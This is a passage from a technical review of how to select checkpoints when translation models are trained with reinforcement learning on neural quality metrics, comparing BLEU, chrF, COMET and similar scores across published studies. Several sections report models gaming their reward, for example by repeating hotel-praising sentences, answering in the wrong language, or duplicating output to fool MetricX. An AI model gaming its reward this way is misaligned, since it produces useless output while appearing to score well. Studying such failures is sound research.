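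Evidence from outside translation also suggests that dividing by the standard deviation can do harm. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the noise in a GRPO update. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples it if everything else stays the same. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), a study of document search, sampling noise made the reward vary by only about 0.00001. GRPO scaled this up to a variance of 1, and training failed. Training improved substantially when the average was still subtracted but the division was removed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also reports better results without the division when the reward comes from a noisy neural model, but little difference when rewards are sparse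 and contain no noise.

Nobody has run the same test on the Tibetan model. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report that the variance shrank late in training, but they publish no curve of the variance or the reward, and no run without the division. The Yoruba result also fits their account poorly, because that model collapsed on the short schedule, where $\varepsilon$ was supposed to be enough.

### Instability or an exploited metric?

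When a model exploits a metric, the reward stays high or keeps rising while quality falls. Reward variance can collapse even if the metric doesn't score bad translations above good ones, and the average reward may well then fall along with quality.

Exploitation doesn't show up in the training metric, even on validation sentences, but the damage may show up if the model has merely become unstable. Without reward curves to show which happened, the Tibetan collapse is strong evidence for choosing a checkpoint before the end of the run, but weaker evidence that the choice must rest on an independent metric.

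Exploitation may still have played a part in Tibetan. Before training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested whether their reward tracked translation quality. For 50 sentences per language, they prepared the human translation, four increasingly damaged copies and a nonsense text. They then correlated the score with the quality rank, where a perfect metric would come close to −1. COMET-Kiwi reached between −0.81 and −0.95 in the other 12 languages but only −0.119 in Tibetan. COMET-Kiwi's half of the Tibetan reward therefore carried almost no information about quality.

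LaBSE, the other half of the reward, reached −0.890, and the average of the two reached −0.872. The combined reward could therefore separate good Tibetan translations from nonsense. But this test is easier than training, where the reward must rank 12 similar translations from one model. In Yoruba, COMET-Kiwi reached −0.813 and the combined reward −0.929, so a complete failure to measure quality is unlikely to explain both collapses.

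Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect exploitation in another Yoruba run, which used the larger model and English sources. At its best checkpoint on the short schedule, chrF++ was 0.12 points higher than before training, but COMET-22 was 0.006 lower. These changes are too small to confirm or rule out exploitation.

### Text that the metric overrates

Exploitation is easier to recognise when researchers publish the training metric alongside other scores. In an early example, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models in two stages. They began with ordinary training and chose the checkpoint by BLEU. They then applied minimum risk training with one metric at a time and chose the checkpoint by that same metric.

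With BLEURT as the training metric, the chosen English–German checkpoint scored 15% higher on BLEURT than the model had before the second stage, but its BLEU score had fallen to zero. For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced one of two nearly identical German sentences praising a hotel's location and staff. One of them scored 0.87 on BLEURT against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you." Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score highly against any reference.

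The paper traces the hotel sentences to the training data, which contained many hotel reviews. The model could already produce such sentences easily, and BLEURT gave them high scores. Training a German–English model on BARTScore, another neural metric, made it repeat "Mallorca!" over and over.

Quality estimation metrics have weaknesses too, although they might seem to rule out universal translations because they compare the output with the source. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3, an eight-billion-parameter language model, on 1,016 combinations of source and target language. The reward was reference-free MetricX-24, with the sign reversed so that scores ran from −25 to 0 and higher was better. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards.

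MetricX-24 could not reliably identify which language the user wanted. In one English-to-Chinese example, an English paraphrase of the source scored −0.66, close to perfect, while a Chinese translation with invented details scored −3.70. The failure showed up in spBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses one fixed tokenizer for all languages. For translation out of seven representative languages, spBLEU fell from 15.73 to 1.47.

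Training a much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, exposed another weakness in the metric. MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference translation, and it receives all its inputs as one piece of text. The small model learned to write its translation twice, and the metric scored it highly because it treated the second copy as a matching reference. In preliminary experiments the small model did this in every output, though the larger models did not.

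The training metric can also measure the translation that developers care about only indirectly. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) had NLLB-200 translate English sentences into another language and back. The reward measured how closely the returned English matched the original, so training needed no human translations. When they used BLEURT to measure this match for Central Aymara, a language of the Andes, BLEURT rose while the chrF++ score of the Aymara translations fell sharply on the validation set.

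Round-trip training can give bad Aymara a high reward, since the reward compares only the English sentences. But when Attia and Fikri used chrF++ for that comparison, the same model's Aymara translations improved from 24.38 to 28.13 chrF++ on the test set. The fall under BLEURT therefore seems to come from the choice of metric, at least in the one language and model size for which they show BLEURT results. They give those results only as curves, so the exact size of the fall is unclear.

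The chrF++ run may look better than it is because the reward and the test use the same formula, although the reward is computed on English and the test on Aymara. Two other measures also improved after training: a separate language model assigned the Aymara translations slightly higher probability, and BERTScore for the returned English rose from 0.48 to 0.55. In Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, both measures fell slightly while chrF++ rose, so a rule-based training metric can also miss changes that other measures detect.

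*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports a similar divergence in a language model that reasons before it translates. When COMET or COMET-Kiwi was the only reward, its score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly. The model had begun to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, so the researchers added BLEU to the reward.

### Choosing between trained models with spBLEU

Liu and colleagues repaired their reward in two steps. First, a program that identifies languages gave the lowest possible reward to any output in the wrong one. This brought the share of wrong-language outputs down to 3.96%, but the two reporting metrics now disagreed. Compared with the original model, xCOMET rose from 65.73 to 70.84 while spBLEU fell from 15.73 to 12.38. (They gave wrong-language outputs the minimum xCOMET score, because xCOMET alone had given 97.90 to a Korean translation when the task called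 for Chinese.)

They blame the fall in spBLEU on translations that added material. The trained model's outputs averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 in the references, but the original model's averaged 83, so average length doesn't show whether this explanation is correct.

The second step added a reward for matching each word of the source with a word in the translation, which penalises both additions and omissions. To choose the weight, $\alpha$, of this term, Liu and colleagues trained six models and compared them on the FLORES-101 validation set. Bold marks the best score in each column.

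| Weight $\alpha$ | spBLEU | MetricX-24 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | **−4.38** | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | **73.99** |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | **19.71** | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

The model trained without the word-matching term scored best on MetricX-24, the training metric. Liu and colleagues instead used spBLEU to choose $\alpha = 20$. They argued that a fixed formula is more reliable for languages with little data, and that training on a neural metric can inflate scores on neural metrics. They were choosing between separate training runs, but the same reasoning applies to checkpoints of a single run.

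Human raters favored the final model over the original. They preferred it in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese pairs and 51% of English–Kannada pairs, and rated another 34% and 39% as ties. They did not compare the models with $\alpha = 5$ and $\alpha = 20$, so the study shows that spBLEU selected a good model but not whether xCOMET would have selected a better one.

### Runs in which the scores rose together

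Training on a neural metric doesn't always produce such failures. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) trained the T5-Large model to translate from English into German and French. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update. For the largest datasets, they first kept only the sentence pairs that COMET-QE, an early quality estimation metric, rated highest. For German, they kept 500,000 of 4.5 million pairs.

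These are the English–German results on the filtered data. In the last row, the model had no reinforcement learning, and COMET-QE was used to choose among 100 candidate translations of each sentence.

| Method | BLEU | chrF | COMET | COMET-QE | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.45 | 62.0 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 |
| Trained on BLEU | 35.55 | 62.1 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
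| Trained on COMET | 35.90 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 |
| Trained on COMET-QE | 35.96 | 62.3 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 |
| Reranked with COMET-QE | 31.46 | 58.7 | 87.1 | 53.8 | 75.9 |

Training on COMET or COMET-QE raised BLEU, chrF and COMET together. In French, training on COMET raised BLEU from 35.62 to 36.62. But BLEURT, which was not a reward in any of these runs, stayed level or fell slightly with either reward.

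The table suggests why overoptimisation did not harm these models. Training on COMET-QE raised its score by only 2.7 points, less than a quarter of the 11.8-point gain from reranking, which lowered BLEU by four points. The training runs may simply have ended before the peak of the overoptimisation curve. Training on BLEU also raised COMET and COMET-QE slightly more than training on those metrics did, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra training, whichever metric supplied the reward.

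Ramos and colleagues emphasize clean data more. On the unfiltered English–German data, training on COMET-QE lowered BLEU from 35.04 to 34.21, although COMET rose from 84.4 to 85.6. Starting from the same model but using only filtered sentences for reinforcement learning raised BLEU to 35.48. COMET-QE needs no reference, so better references in the reward cannot explain the improvement. Cleaner source sentences are a more likely cause, though a difference of about one BLEU point in a single comparison is modest evidence.

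### What separates these runs?

No study has varied all the relevant conditions one at a time, so comparisons across studies can only rule out simple explanations. The table includes two more results from Yan and colleagues, one for BLEURT in the opposite direction and one for COMET.

| Run | Training metric | Source of candidates | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English–Tibetan | COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE | Sampling | chrF++ below 2 |
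| Attia and Fikri, English–Aymara | BLEURT | Sampling | chrF++ collapsed |
| Liu and colleagues, many languages | MetricX-24 | Sampling | spBLEU from 15.73 to 1.47 |
| Yan and colleagues, English–German | BLEURT | Beam search | BLEU fell to zero |
| Yan and colleagues, German–English | BLEURT | Beam search | BLEU fell by 1.3% |
| Yan and colleagues, English–German | COMET | Beam search | BLEU fell by 14.8% |
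| Ramos and colleagues, English–German | COMET-QE | Beam search | BLEU from 35.45 to 35.96 |

Several failures involve languages for which the metric was trained on few human ratings. Scarce ratings probably raise the risk, but BLEURT also failed on German, which is among the best-covered languages. Yan and colleagues got the hotel sentences even with beam search, which gives a model fewer chances than sampling to produce strange text that scores well.

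Their experiments offer the best-controlled comparison because they kept the method the same while varying the metric and languages. When translating from English, training on BLEURT caused collapse in German and Chinese and halved BLEU in Finnish. In the three directions into English, BLEU fell by between 1% and 7%, and COMET rose. Training on COMET caused no collapse in any direction. The outcome in these runs depended mostly on whether the metric had an exploitable weakness in the target language.

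BLEURT also peaked later in the runs that went wrong, after 1,400 to 5,750 steps, compared with 100 to 550 in the runs into English. The step counts don't show whether longer training led the models to exploit a weakness in BLEURT or exploiting a weakness kept the score rising for longer. The size of the rise isn't a clear warning either. In Finnish, BLEURT rose by only 2.2% while BLEU halved.

Extra training constraints helped in more than one study. Yan and colleagues removed the universal translations by averaging BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. Mixing the BLEURT objective with the ordinary training loss also stopped the collapse. Liu and colleagues needed both the language check and the word-matching term. These constraints make the choice of checkpoint less critical, but each addresses a failure the researchers already knew about.

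In the runs that do go wrong, selecting checkpoints by a rule-based metric would easily have ruled out the collapsed ones, but it might also have ruled out useful ones. Early in the English–German run, before the hotel sentences took over, COMET and another neural metric, UniTE, had improved along with BLEURT, while BLEU and BERTScore had already dropped. When Yan and colleagues trained on COMET, the checkpoint with the highest COMET score had a lower BLEU score than the starting model in all six directions. Choosing by BLEU would have meant going back to an earlier checkpoint or giving up the metric training, even if readers preferred the later translations.

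## What do rule-based metrics miss when they choose?

BLEU and chrF have no learned weights, so no stock sentence can score well against every reference. The hotel sentences that BLEURT rated highly would get a BLEU score of zero against most references. To raise BLEU, a model has to produce more of the words a human translator chose.

Results from WMT's 2025 metrics competition suggest that tuning translation systems on automatic metrics distorts rule-based metrics less than neural ones. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with human rankings of about 20 translation systems per language pair. Developers had tuned some of those systems on automatic metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems they suspected of this, the agreement of COMET-22, a neural metric, with the human rankings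 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement barely changed for the rule-based metrics chrF (0.789 to 0.786) and BLEU (0.770 to 0.769).

Rule-based metrics need no human ratings, so developers can also use them in languages where neural metrics are unreliable. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) compared three language models in Fongbe, a language spoken in Benin. Human raters gave one model twice the score of the others, but all three had BERTScores between 0.832 and 0.884. BLEU and chrF++ ranked the best model first but reversed the order of the other two. In Hausa, they ranked the wrong model first.

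Neural metrics can still be the better choice when ratings are scarce. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that MetricX and COMET agreed with human judges more than chrF++ and BLEU did, although neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto. BLEU was close to random for translation from Spanish into Esperanto. Developers have to test the metrics in the language they are working with, as Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did with damaged translations in Tibetan.

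### A wrong translation that scores higher

Suppose a medicine leaflet has the reference "patients must not take this medicine with milk", and two checkpoints translate the line differently.

| Output | Meaning | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients must take this medicine with milk | reversed | 61.3 | 88.5 |
| patients must never take this medicine with milk | correct | 59.5 | 86.5 |

For the dangerous output, the BLEU precisions are 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 2/4. Their product is 1/4, and its fourth root is 0.707. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so a brevity penalty of 0.867 lowers the score to 0.613. For the correct output, the precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 1/8, which gives a score of 0.595 with no penalty. The precisions are lower because an unexpected word prevents a match in every sequence that contains it, while a missing word affects only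 the sequences that cross the gap. A slightly freer version, "patients should never take this medicine with milk", scores 0.541.

*Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) notes that BLEU gives every word of the reference the same weight. "Not" therefore counts no more than "this". If a checkpoint drops one "not" in a hundred sentences and slightly rephrases all of them, the harmless rephrasing will cause nearly all of the fall in BLEU.

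A second reference with "must never" would give the correct output a perfect score. In *BLEUBERI* (2025), a study of how language models follow instructions, BLEU agreed with human preferences more often as the number of references rose. Agreement reached 74.2% with up to five references. But each extra reference requires paying for another translation of the validation set.

The quality of the reference matters too. In three of the WMT 2025 language pairs, human raters placed the reference well below the best systems. In English–Russian, it ranked between 9th and 11th out of 19. BLEU and chrF's agreement with human rankings was about 0.15 lower in these three pairs than in pairs with excellent references, while COMET-22's was 0.04 lower. A checkpoint that translates better than the reference may therefore get a lower score for doing so.

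BLEU also depends on tokenisation, the step that splits text into words. Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so a tokeniser has to infer where each word ends. BLEU might therefore rank the same checkpoints differently with different tokenisers. chrF avoids this problem by counting characters. Even so, *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) found that differences in chrF were less reliable for Chinese, Japanese and Korean than for other languages.

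### A fall in BLEU without a clear fall in quality

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, tested whether training on BLEURT improves translations or only the score. They started with four ordinary models that translated into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. For each source sentence, beam search produced ten candidates. The loss used only the candidate with the highest reward, $Y^+$, and the one with the lowest, $Y^-$:

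$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - s(Y^+) + s(Y^-)\big), \qquad m = \alpha\,\big(R(Y^+) - R(Y^-)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $s$ is the model's own score for a candidate. The loss reaches zero once the model scores the better candidate above the worse one by the margin $m$, which grows with the difference between their rewards. Every 20 steps, Shu and colleagues measured the reward on validation sentences, and they kept the checkpoint where it was highest, so they used the same metric to train the model and to choose the checkpoint. They also trained models on smoothed BLEU, a version of BLEU suited to single sentences.

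BLEURT training had these effects on the test sets:

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

Shu and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the translations from before and after training. Three workers judged each of 50 sentences per language, mostly by reading the reference, since few of them knew the source language. They judged adequacy (whether the meaning is right), fluency, and coverage (whether anything is missing). The table gives the share of sentences on which the majority preferred the BLEURT-trained model, then the share on which the majority preferred the original. The rest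 were ties.

| Source language | Adequacy | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 21% v 19% | 17% v 20% | 23% v 12% |
| Russian | 26% v 19% | 22% v 22% | 25% v 18% |
| Japanese | 26% v 29% | 24% v 22% | 22% v 20% |
| All three | 24% v 22% | 21% v 21% | 23% v 17% |

The evidence is weaker than Shu and colleagues suggest when they conclude that BLEURT training clearly improved coverage and improved adequacy overall, if unevenly. On coverage, the BLEURT model had roughly 35 wins and 26 losses against the original across about 150 sentences, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. The model trained on smoothed BLEU beat the original by a wider margin than the BLEURT model did on adequacy (26% against 16%) and by the same margin on coverage (22% against 16%). When the workers compared the two trained models directly, the BLEURT model had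 a small lead on both measures.

They also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. In one, the model had changed "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "the latest scientific breakthroughs", where the reference had "recent scientific achievements". The sample is biased towards BLEURT because it contains only translations that BLEURT had scored higher.

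The study shows that a large fall in BLEU can leave readers almost evenly divided. The Japanese model lost eight BLEU points, more than a quarter of its score, yet the workers' votes were close on all three questions.

If the validation scores resembled the test scores, selecting by BLEU would have ruled out the published checkpoints for German, Russian and Japanese, because the original models scored higher. It would have meant using an earlier checkpoint or abandoning BLEURT training altogether. If the gains in coverage are real, the German and Russian runs would have stopped too early. In Japanese, an earlier checkpoint would have lost little that the workers noticed. Shu and colleagues publish no BLEU curve, so it is unknown how early each run would have stopped.

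### How many points mean a better translation?

Kocmi and colleagues measured how often the translation system with the better metric score is also the one humans judge to be better. They grouped 6,530 pairs of systems by the size of the score difference and fitted a curve to the results. The table shows how large the difference in each metric must be to reach a given rate of agreement with human judgement, with COMET-22 on a scale from 0 to 100.

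| Agreement with human ranking | BLEU | chrF | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 1.63 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.94 |

If these figures applied to checkpoints, choosing between two that are half a BLEU point apart would be little better than tossing a coin.

WMT's organisers apply a stricter test, estimating how large a metric difference must be to give 80% confidence that human ratings will differ significantly. On the 2024 data, the threshold for BLEU was 5.4 points for English–German, 11 for English–Spanish and 1.4 for Japanese–Chinese, while the thresholds for chrF were 3.0, 2.1 and 3.5. BLEU's thresholds are also unstable. When the organisers repeated the English–Spanish estimate with one system left out at a time, its precision ranged from 0 to 100%. For 2025, Lavie and colleagues pooled 14 language pairs and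 got steadier thresholds of 3.0 points for BLEU and 2.8 for chrF.

Most of these comparisons involve systems from different teams. Checkpoints from one run have much more in common, which should make BLEU more reliable. Kocmi and colleagues found that a two-point BLEU gain agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems were unrelated. They conclude that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems.

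Training on a neural metric can weaken that advantage by changing how a model words its translations. In Shu and colleagues' Japanese test set, where sentences averaged about 26 words, BLEURT training changed the output by an average of 12.3 words per sentence, compared with 5.6 for BLEU training. A late checkpoint may therefore differ from the original almost as much as an unrelated system does. That would explain how BLEU could fall by eight points, far more than any of these thresholds, without the workers clearly preferring the original. Even in ordinary comparisons, a large BLEU gap doesn't always reflect a difference in quality. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that about a quarter of system pairs three to five BLEU points apart were of similar quality.

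### Choosing training pairs with BLEU

A recent experiment seems to show directly that BLEU chooses worse than COMET. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, to translate sentences with or without the preceding text. For each sentence, the model wrote two translations with that context and two without. The researchers ranked the translations with a metric, then trained the model further to make the higher-ranked translation in each pair more likely.

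These are the average COMET scores for six languages, depending on which metric ranked the pairs:

| Metric used to rank pairs | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 87.11 | 87.15 |
| BLEU | 86.96 | 87.16 |
| COMET | 87.99 | 88.06 |

By this measure, pairs ranked by BLEU taught the model nothing useful. But the measure was COMET, which favours the model trained on pairs ranked by COMET, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also had human annotators check 200 English–Spanish pairs ranked by COMET. The annotators agreed with the ranking in 112 cases, disagreed in 66 and had no preference in 22. That is 63% agreement excluding ties, so COMET's rankings carry real information. The annotators did not check pairs ranked by BLEU, so there is no equivalent figure for BLEU.

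BLEU may still be usable for choosing checkpoints even if it does choose worse pairs. A single synonym can decide the result when comparing two translations of one sentence, but many such differences cancel out when comparing checkpoints by their totals over a whole validation set. Only a general shift in style, such as the one in the Japanese run, still affects the totals.

A metric also affects the model differently in training than in checkpoint selection. English–German training used about 16,500 pairs, and each one pushed the model towards whatever the metric scored higher. Choosing a checkpoint changes no weights, and the worst it can do is select the wrong one from perhaps 200. The comparison is therefore better evidence about BLEU as a training metric than as a selection metric.

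### When BLEU joins the reward

A formula without weights can still be a poor target. Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MT-R1-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with GRPO to reason before translating. One version of the reward used BLEU, another used COMET-Kiwi, and a third added the two together. All three also required the output to follow a fixed format. These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model, with xCOMET as the only score that was never part of a reward:

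| Direction and reward | BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, before training | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| Trained on BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| Trained on COMET-Kiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| Trained on both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |
| English–Chinese, before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| Trained on BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| Trained on COMET-Kiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
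| Trained on both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on BLEU for Chinese-to-English translation raised BLEU by more than five points, while both neural metrics fell by almost three. Feng and colleagues found that the BLEU reward encouraged literal translations, sometimes at the expense of nuance. The model can't get a high BLEU score with a stock sentence, but it can learn to copy the habits of reference translators whether or not they suit the sentence being translated.

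The combined reward improved all three scores in both directions and produced higher BLEU scores than training on BLEU alone, so it looks like the best choice. But a BLEU score of 40.97 from this model is weaker evidence of quality than the same score from a model trained only on COMET-Kiwi. BLEU is now part of the training metric, so its systematic errors can also grow during training, even on fresh validation sentences.

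Switching to chrF for selection would help only a little, because it measures overlap with the same reference. Google's TranslateGemma models include chrF in their reward, so chrF can't serve as an independent check on them. Adding a rule-based metric to the reward may well prevent the collapse described in the previous section, but developers then need another metric for an independent check. The only one left in Feng and colleagues' table is xCOMET, which belongs to the same family as COMET-Kiwi.

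### Stopping too early or too late

Choosing a checkpoint by BLEU risks stopping too early, while choosing by the training metric risks keeping a damaged model. The overoptimisation curve described earlier can be used to estimate roughly how much gain each mistake loses. In the example with a peak at $d = 2.72$, a developer who stops at $d = 1$ still gets 74% of the possible gain, while one who overshoots the peak by the same factor, to about $d = 7.4$, gets none.

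The quality lost by stopping early is also limited, because at worst, selecting by BLEU returns the model from before metric training, whose quality the developer already knows. Further metric training can make the model useless, like the one that kept outputting praise for hotels. When the original model is good enough to release, stopping too early is usually less harmful than training too long.

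Feng and colleagues trained a general language model to optimize COMET-Kiwi. Its English–Chinese xCOMET score rose by 9.5 points, while its BLEU score fell by 8. If even half of the xCOMET gain was real, a developer who selected checkpoints by BLEU would have lost most of the improvement the training was meant to produce.

### BLEU as an alarm for collapse

BLEU might still detect bad checkpoints even if it is too coarse to rank good ones. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) offers some support for this. Across seven sets of translations, average human ratings rose almost linearly with BLEU (correlation 0.94) and chrF++ (0.97). That relationship put the threshold for minimum usability at 23.5 BLEU or 45.1 chrF++.

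A fixed threshold of this kind would fail on the runs described here. The BLEU score of Shu and colleagues' Japanese model fell from 28.8 to 20.8, crossing the BLEU threshold, but the workers saw little difference. In Tibetan, NLLB-200 was far below the chrF++ threshold before metric training began. A more sensible alarm would compare each checkpoint with the starting model.

| Run | Rule-based score | Change | Other evidence |
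|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, English–German, BLEURT | BLEU fell to 0 | −100% | Hotel sentences |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, English–Tibetan | chrF++ from 23.37 to below 2 | over −91% | None needed |
| Liu and colleagues, many languages | spBLEU from 15.73 to 1.47 | −91% | 92% of outputs in the wrong language |
| Shu and colleagues, Japanese–English | BLEU from 28.81 to 20.75 | −28% | Human votes nearly even |
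| Feng and colleagues, English–Chinese | BLEU from 31.14 to 23.07 | −26% | xCOMET rose by 9.5 |
| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, Spanish–Yoruba | chrF++ from 21.50 to 18.07 | −16% | No human ratings |

A threshold that flags any run whose score falls by half would catch the first three runs but not the next two. It would also miss the Yoruba run, which lost much more than its best checkpoint had gained. A stricter threshold that caught Yoruba, such as a 15% drop, would also flag the Japanese and Chinese models. (The percentages are only roughly comparable, because BLEU and chrF++ respond differently to the same change.) Such thresholds are therefore reliable for detecting total collapse but can't separate moderate damage from extensive rephrasing.

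BLEU also changes little when only a few outputs are ruined. If 5% of a checkpoint's translations turned into nonsense and the rest stayed the same, a BLEU score of 30 would fall by only about 1.5 points. Scoring each sentence separately does not solve the problem. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could detect catastrophic translations, defined as those a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and chose the best cut-off for each metric.

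| Rater or metric | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98% | 78% | 86% |
| COMET-Kiwi | 84% | 58% | 55% |
| chrF | 80% | 36% | 17% |
| BLEU | 80% | 39% | 18% |
| Metric that sees only the source | 76% | 18% | 8% |

Many of these failures were translations in the wrong language, dialect or script. The high Arabic scores mean little, since a metric that didn't take the translation as input did almost as well. The Serbian result is puzzling because some systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, and such a translation should share almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference.

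A language identification program would catch many of these cases directly, as it did for Liu and colleagues. For a fall of 15 to 30%, the quickest check is to read twenty translated sentences, which would be enough to tell whether the model now rephrases more freely or has begun to repeat itself.

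## Is a different neural metric independent enough?

A second neural metric should handle rephrasing better than BLEU and chrF, and the model hasn't been trained to raise its score on it. Finkelstein and colleagues relied on the 2020 version of COMET for this reason when they reported results for models trained on translations chosen by BLEURT and MetricX. The check works only if the two metrics don't have the same errors.

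Two good metrics will agree most of the time because both follow quality, so agreement alone is no cause for concern. What matters is whether their errors are related. Suppose the training metric gives a translation the score $Q + e_1$ and a second metric gives it $Q + e_2$, where $Q$ is true quality. The formula given earlier for normally distributed errors that don't depend on quality shows how much quality rises, on average, for each extra point on the training metric. For the second metric's rise, the formula has one more term, the covariance of the two errors:

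$$\frac{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Cov}(e_1,e_2)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(e_1)}$$

If the errors are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the second metric rises exactly as much as quality. If all three variances are 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, quality rises by 0.5 points and the second metric by 0.75.

The two metrics in that example have a correlation of 0.75. They would have the same correlation if their errors were unrelated and each had a third of the variance of quality, but then the second metric would show the true gain. Developers therefore can't tell from the correlation between scores whether a metric is safe to use as a check.

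### What COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi have in common

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used COMET-Kiwi in their reward and COMET-22 among their reported scores, so it matters how closely these two are related.

COMET-22 and COMET-Kiwi both start from a pretrained language model, called the encoder. According to Unbabel, the translation company that develops COMET, the public version of COMET-22 builds on XLM-R. The public COMET-Kiwi builds on InfoXLM, according to Hugging Face's *wmt22-cometkiwi-da-marian* page. The two encoders are different networks with the same number of layers. If two metrics share an encoder that represents 1970 and 1980 almost identically, both will have trouble detecting when a translation confuses those years.

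The human ratings overlap more clearly. Rei, de Souza and colleagues (2022), in *COMET-22*, trained the main part of their metric on direct assessments that WMT collected from 2017 to 2020. Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, started with the 2017 to 2019 assessments, about 657,000 ratings in 24 language pairs, and added ratings from WMT's quality estimation task. Both metrics could therefore miss any kind of error that the raters overlooked in those years. *COMET-22* cites evidence that these ratings are too noisy to judge good translation systems.

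All nine people who wrote *COMET-22* also wrote *CometKiwi*, with three others. In the 2022 metrics competition, they entered each metric as a weighted average of two models, one of which was the same in both. The shared model is a network that also marks wrong words.

COMET-Kiwi differs mainly in not using a reference, which seems to cause some errors and prevent others. On a test with planted mistakes, the reference-free entry was more robust than COMET-22. Its developers suspect that using a reference can lead a metric to give too much credit for overlapping words.

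Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured how well metrics agree on English–Chinese translations of the same sentence. COMET-22 had a correlation of 0.75 with BLEURT, 0.67 with chrF and 0.56 with COMET-Kiwi. It agrees more with chrF than with COMET-Kiwi, probably because COMET-22 and chrF compare the translation with the same reference. This ranking changes once a system optimises COMET-22.

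### Interference through training data

Pombal and colleagues study metric interference, which occurs when the same or related metrics are used both to build a system and to evaluate it. They write the score as $\mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the evaluation metric, $x$ the source, $r$ the reference, and $h(x; \mathcal{M}')$ a translation influenced by a metric $\mathcal{M}'$. Interference is direct when $\mathcal{M}'$ is used to choose the translation, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it affects the translation through the model's weights. Training on a metric and choosing a checkpoint with one are both indirect. Pombal and colleagues tested neither, but they did test using a metric to select training data, which is also indirect.

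They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. One model got a random sample, and the others each got the pairs that COMET-Kiwi, xCOMET or MetricX-23 rated best. Any two sets shared at most about 3% of their combined pairs. These are the English–Chinese results, with reference-free versions of the last three metrics. Lower is better for MetricX-23, and bold marks the best score in each column.

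| Data chosen by | BLEU | COMET-22 | COMET-Kiwi | xCOMET | MetricX-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 21.70 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| COMET-Kiwi | **26.16** | **79.28** | **72.99** | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 24.16 | 77.51 | 68.54 | **74.75** | 3.30 |
| MetricX-23 | 23.07 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 73.81 | **2.44** |

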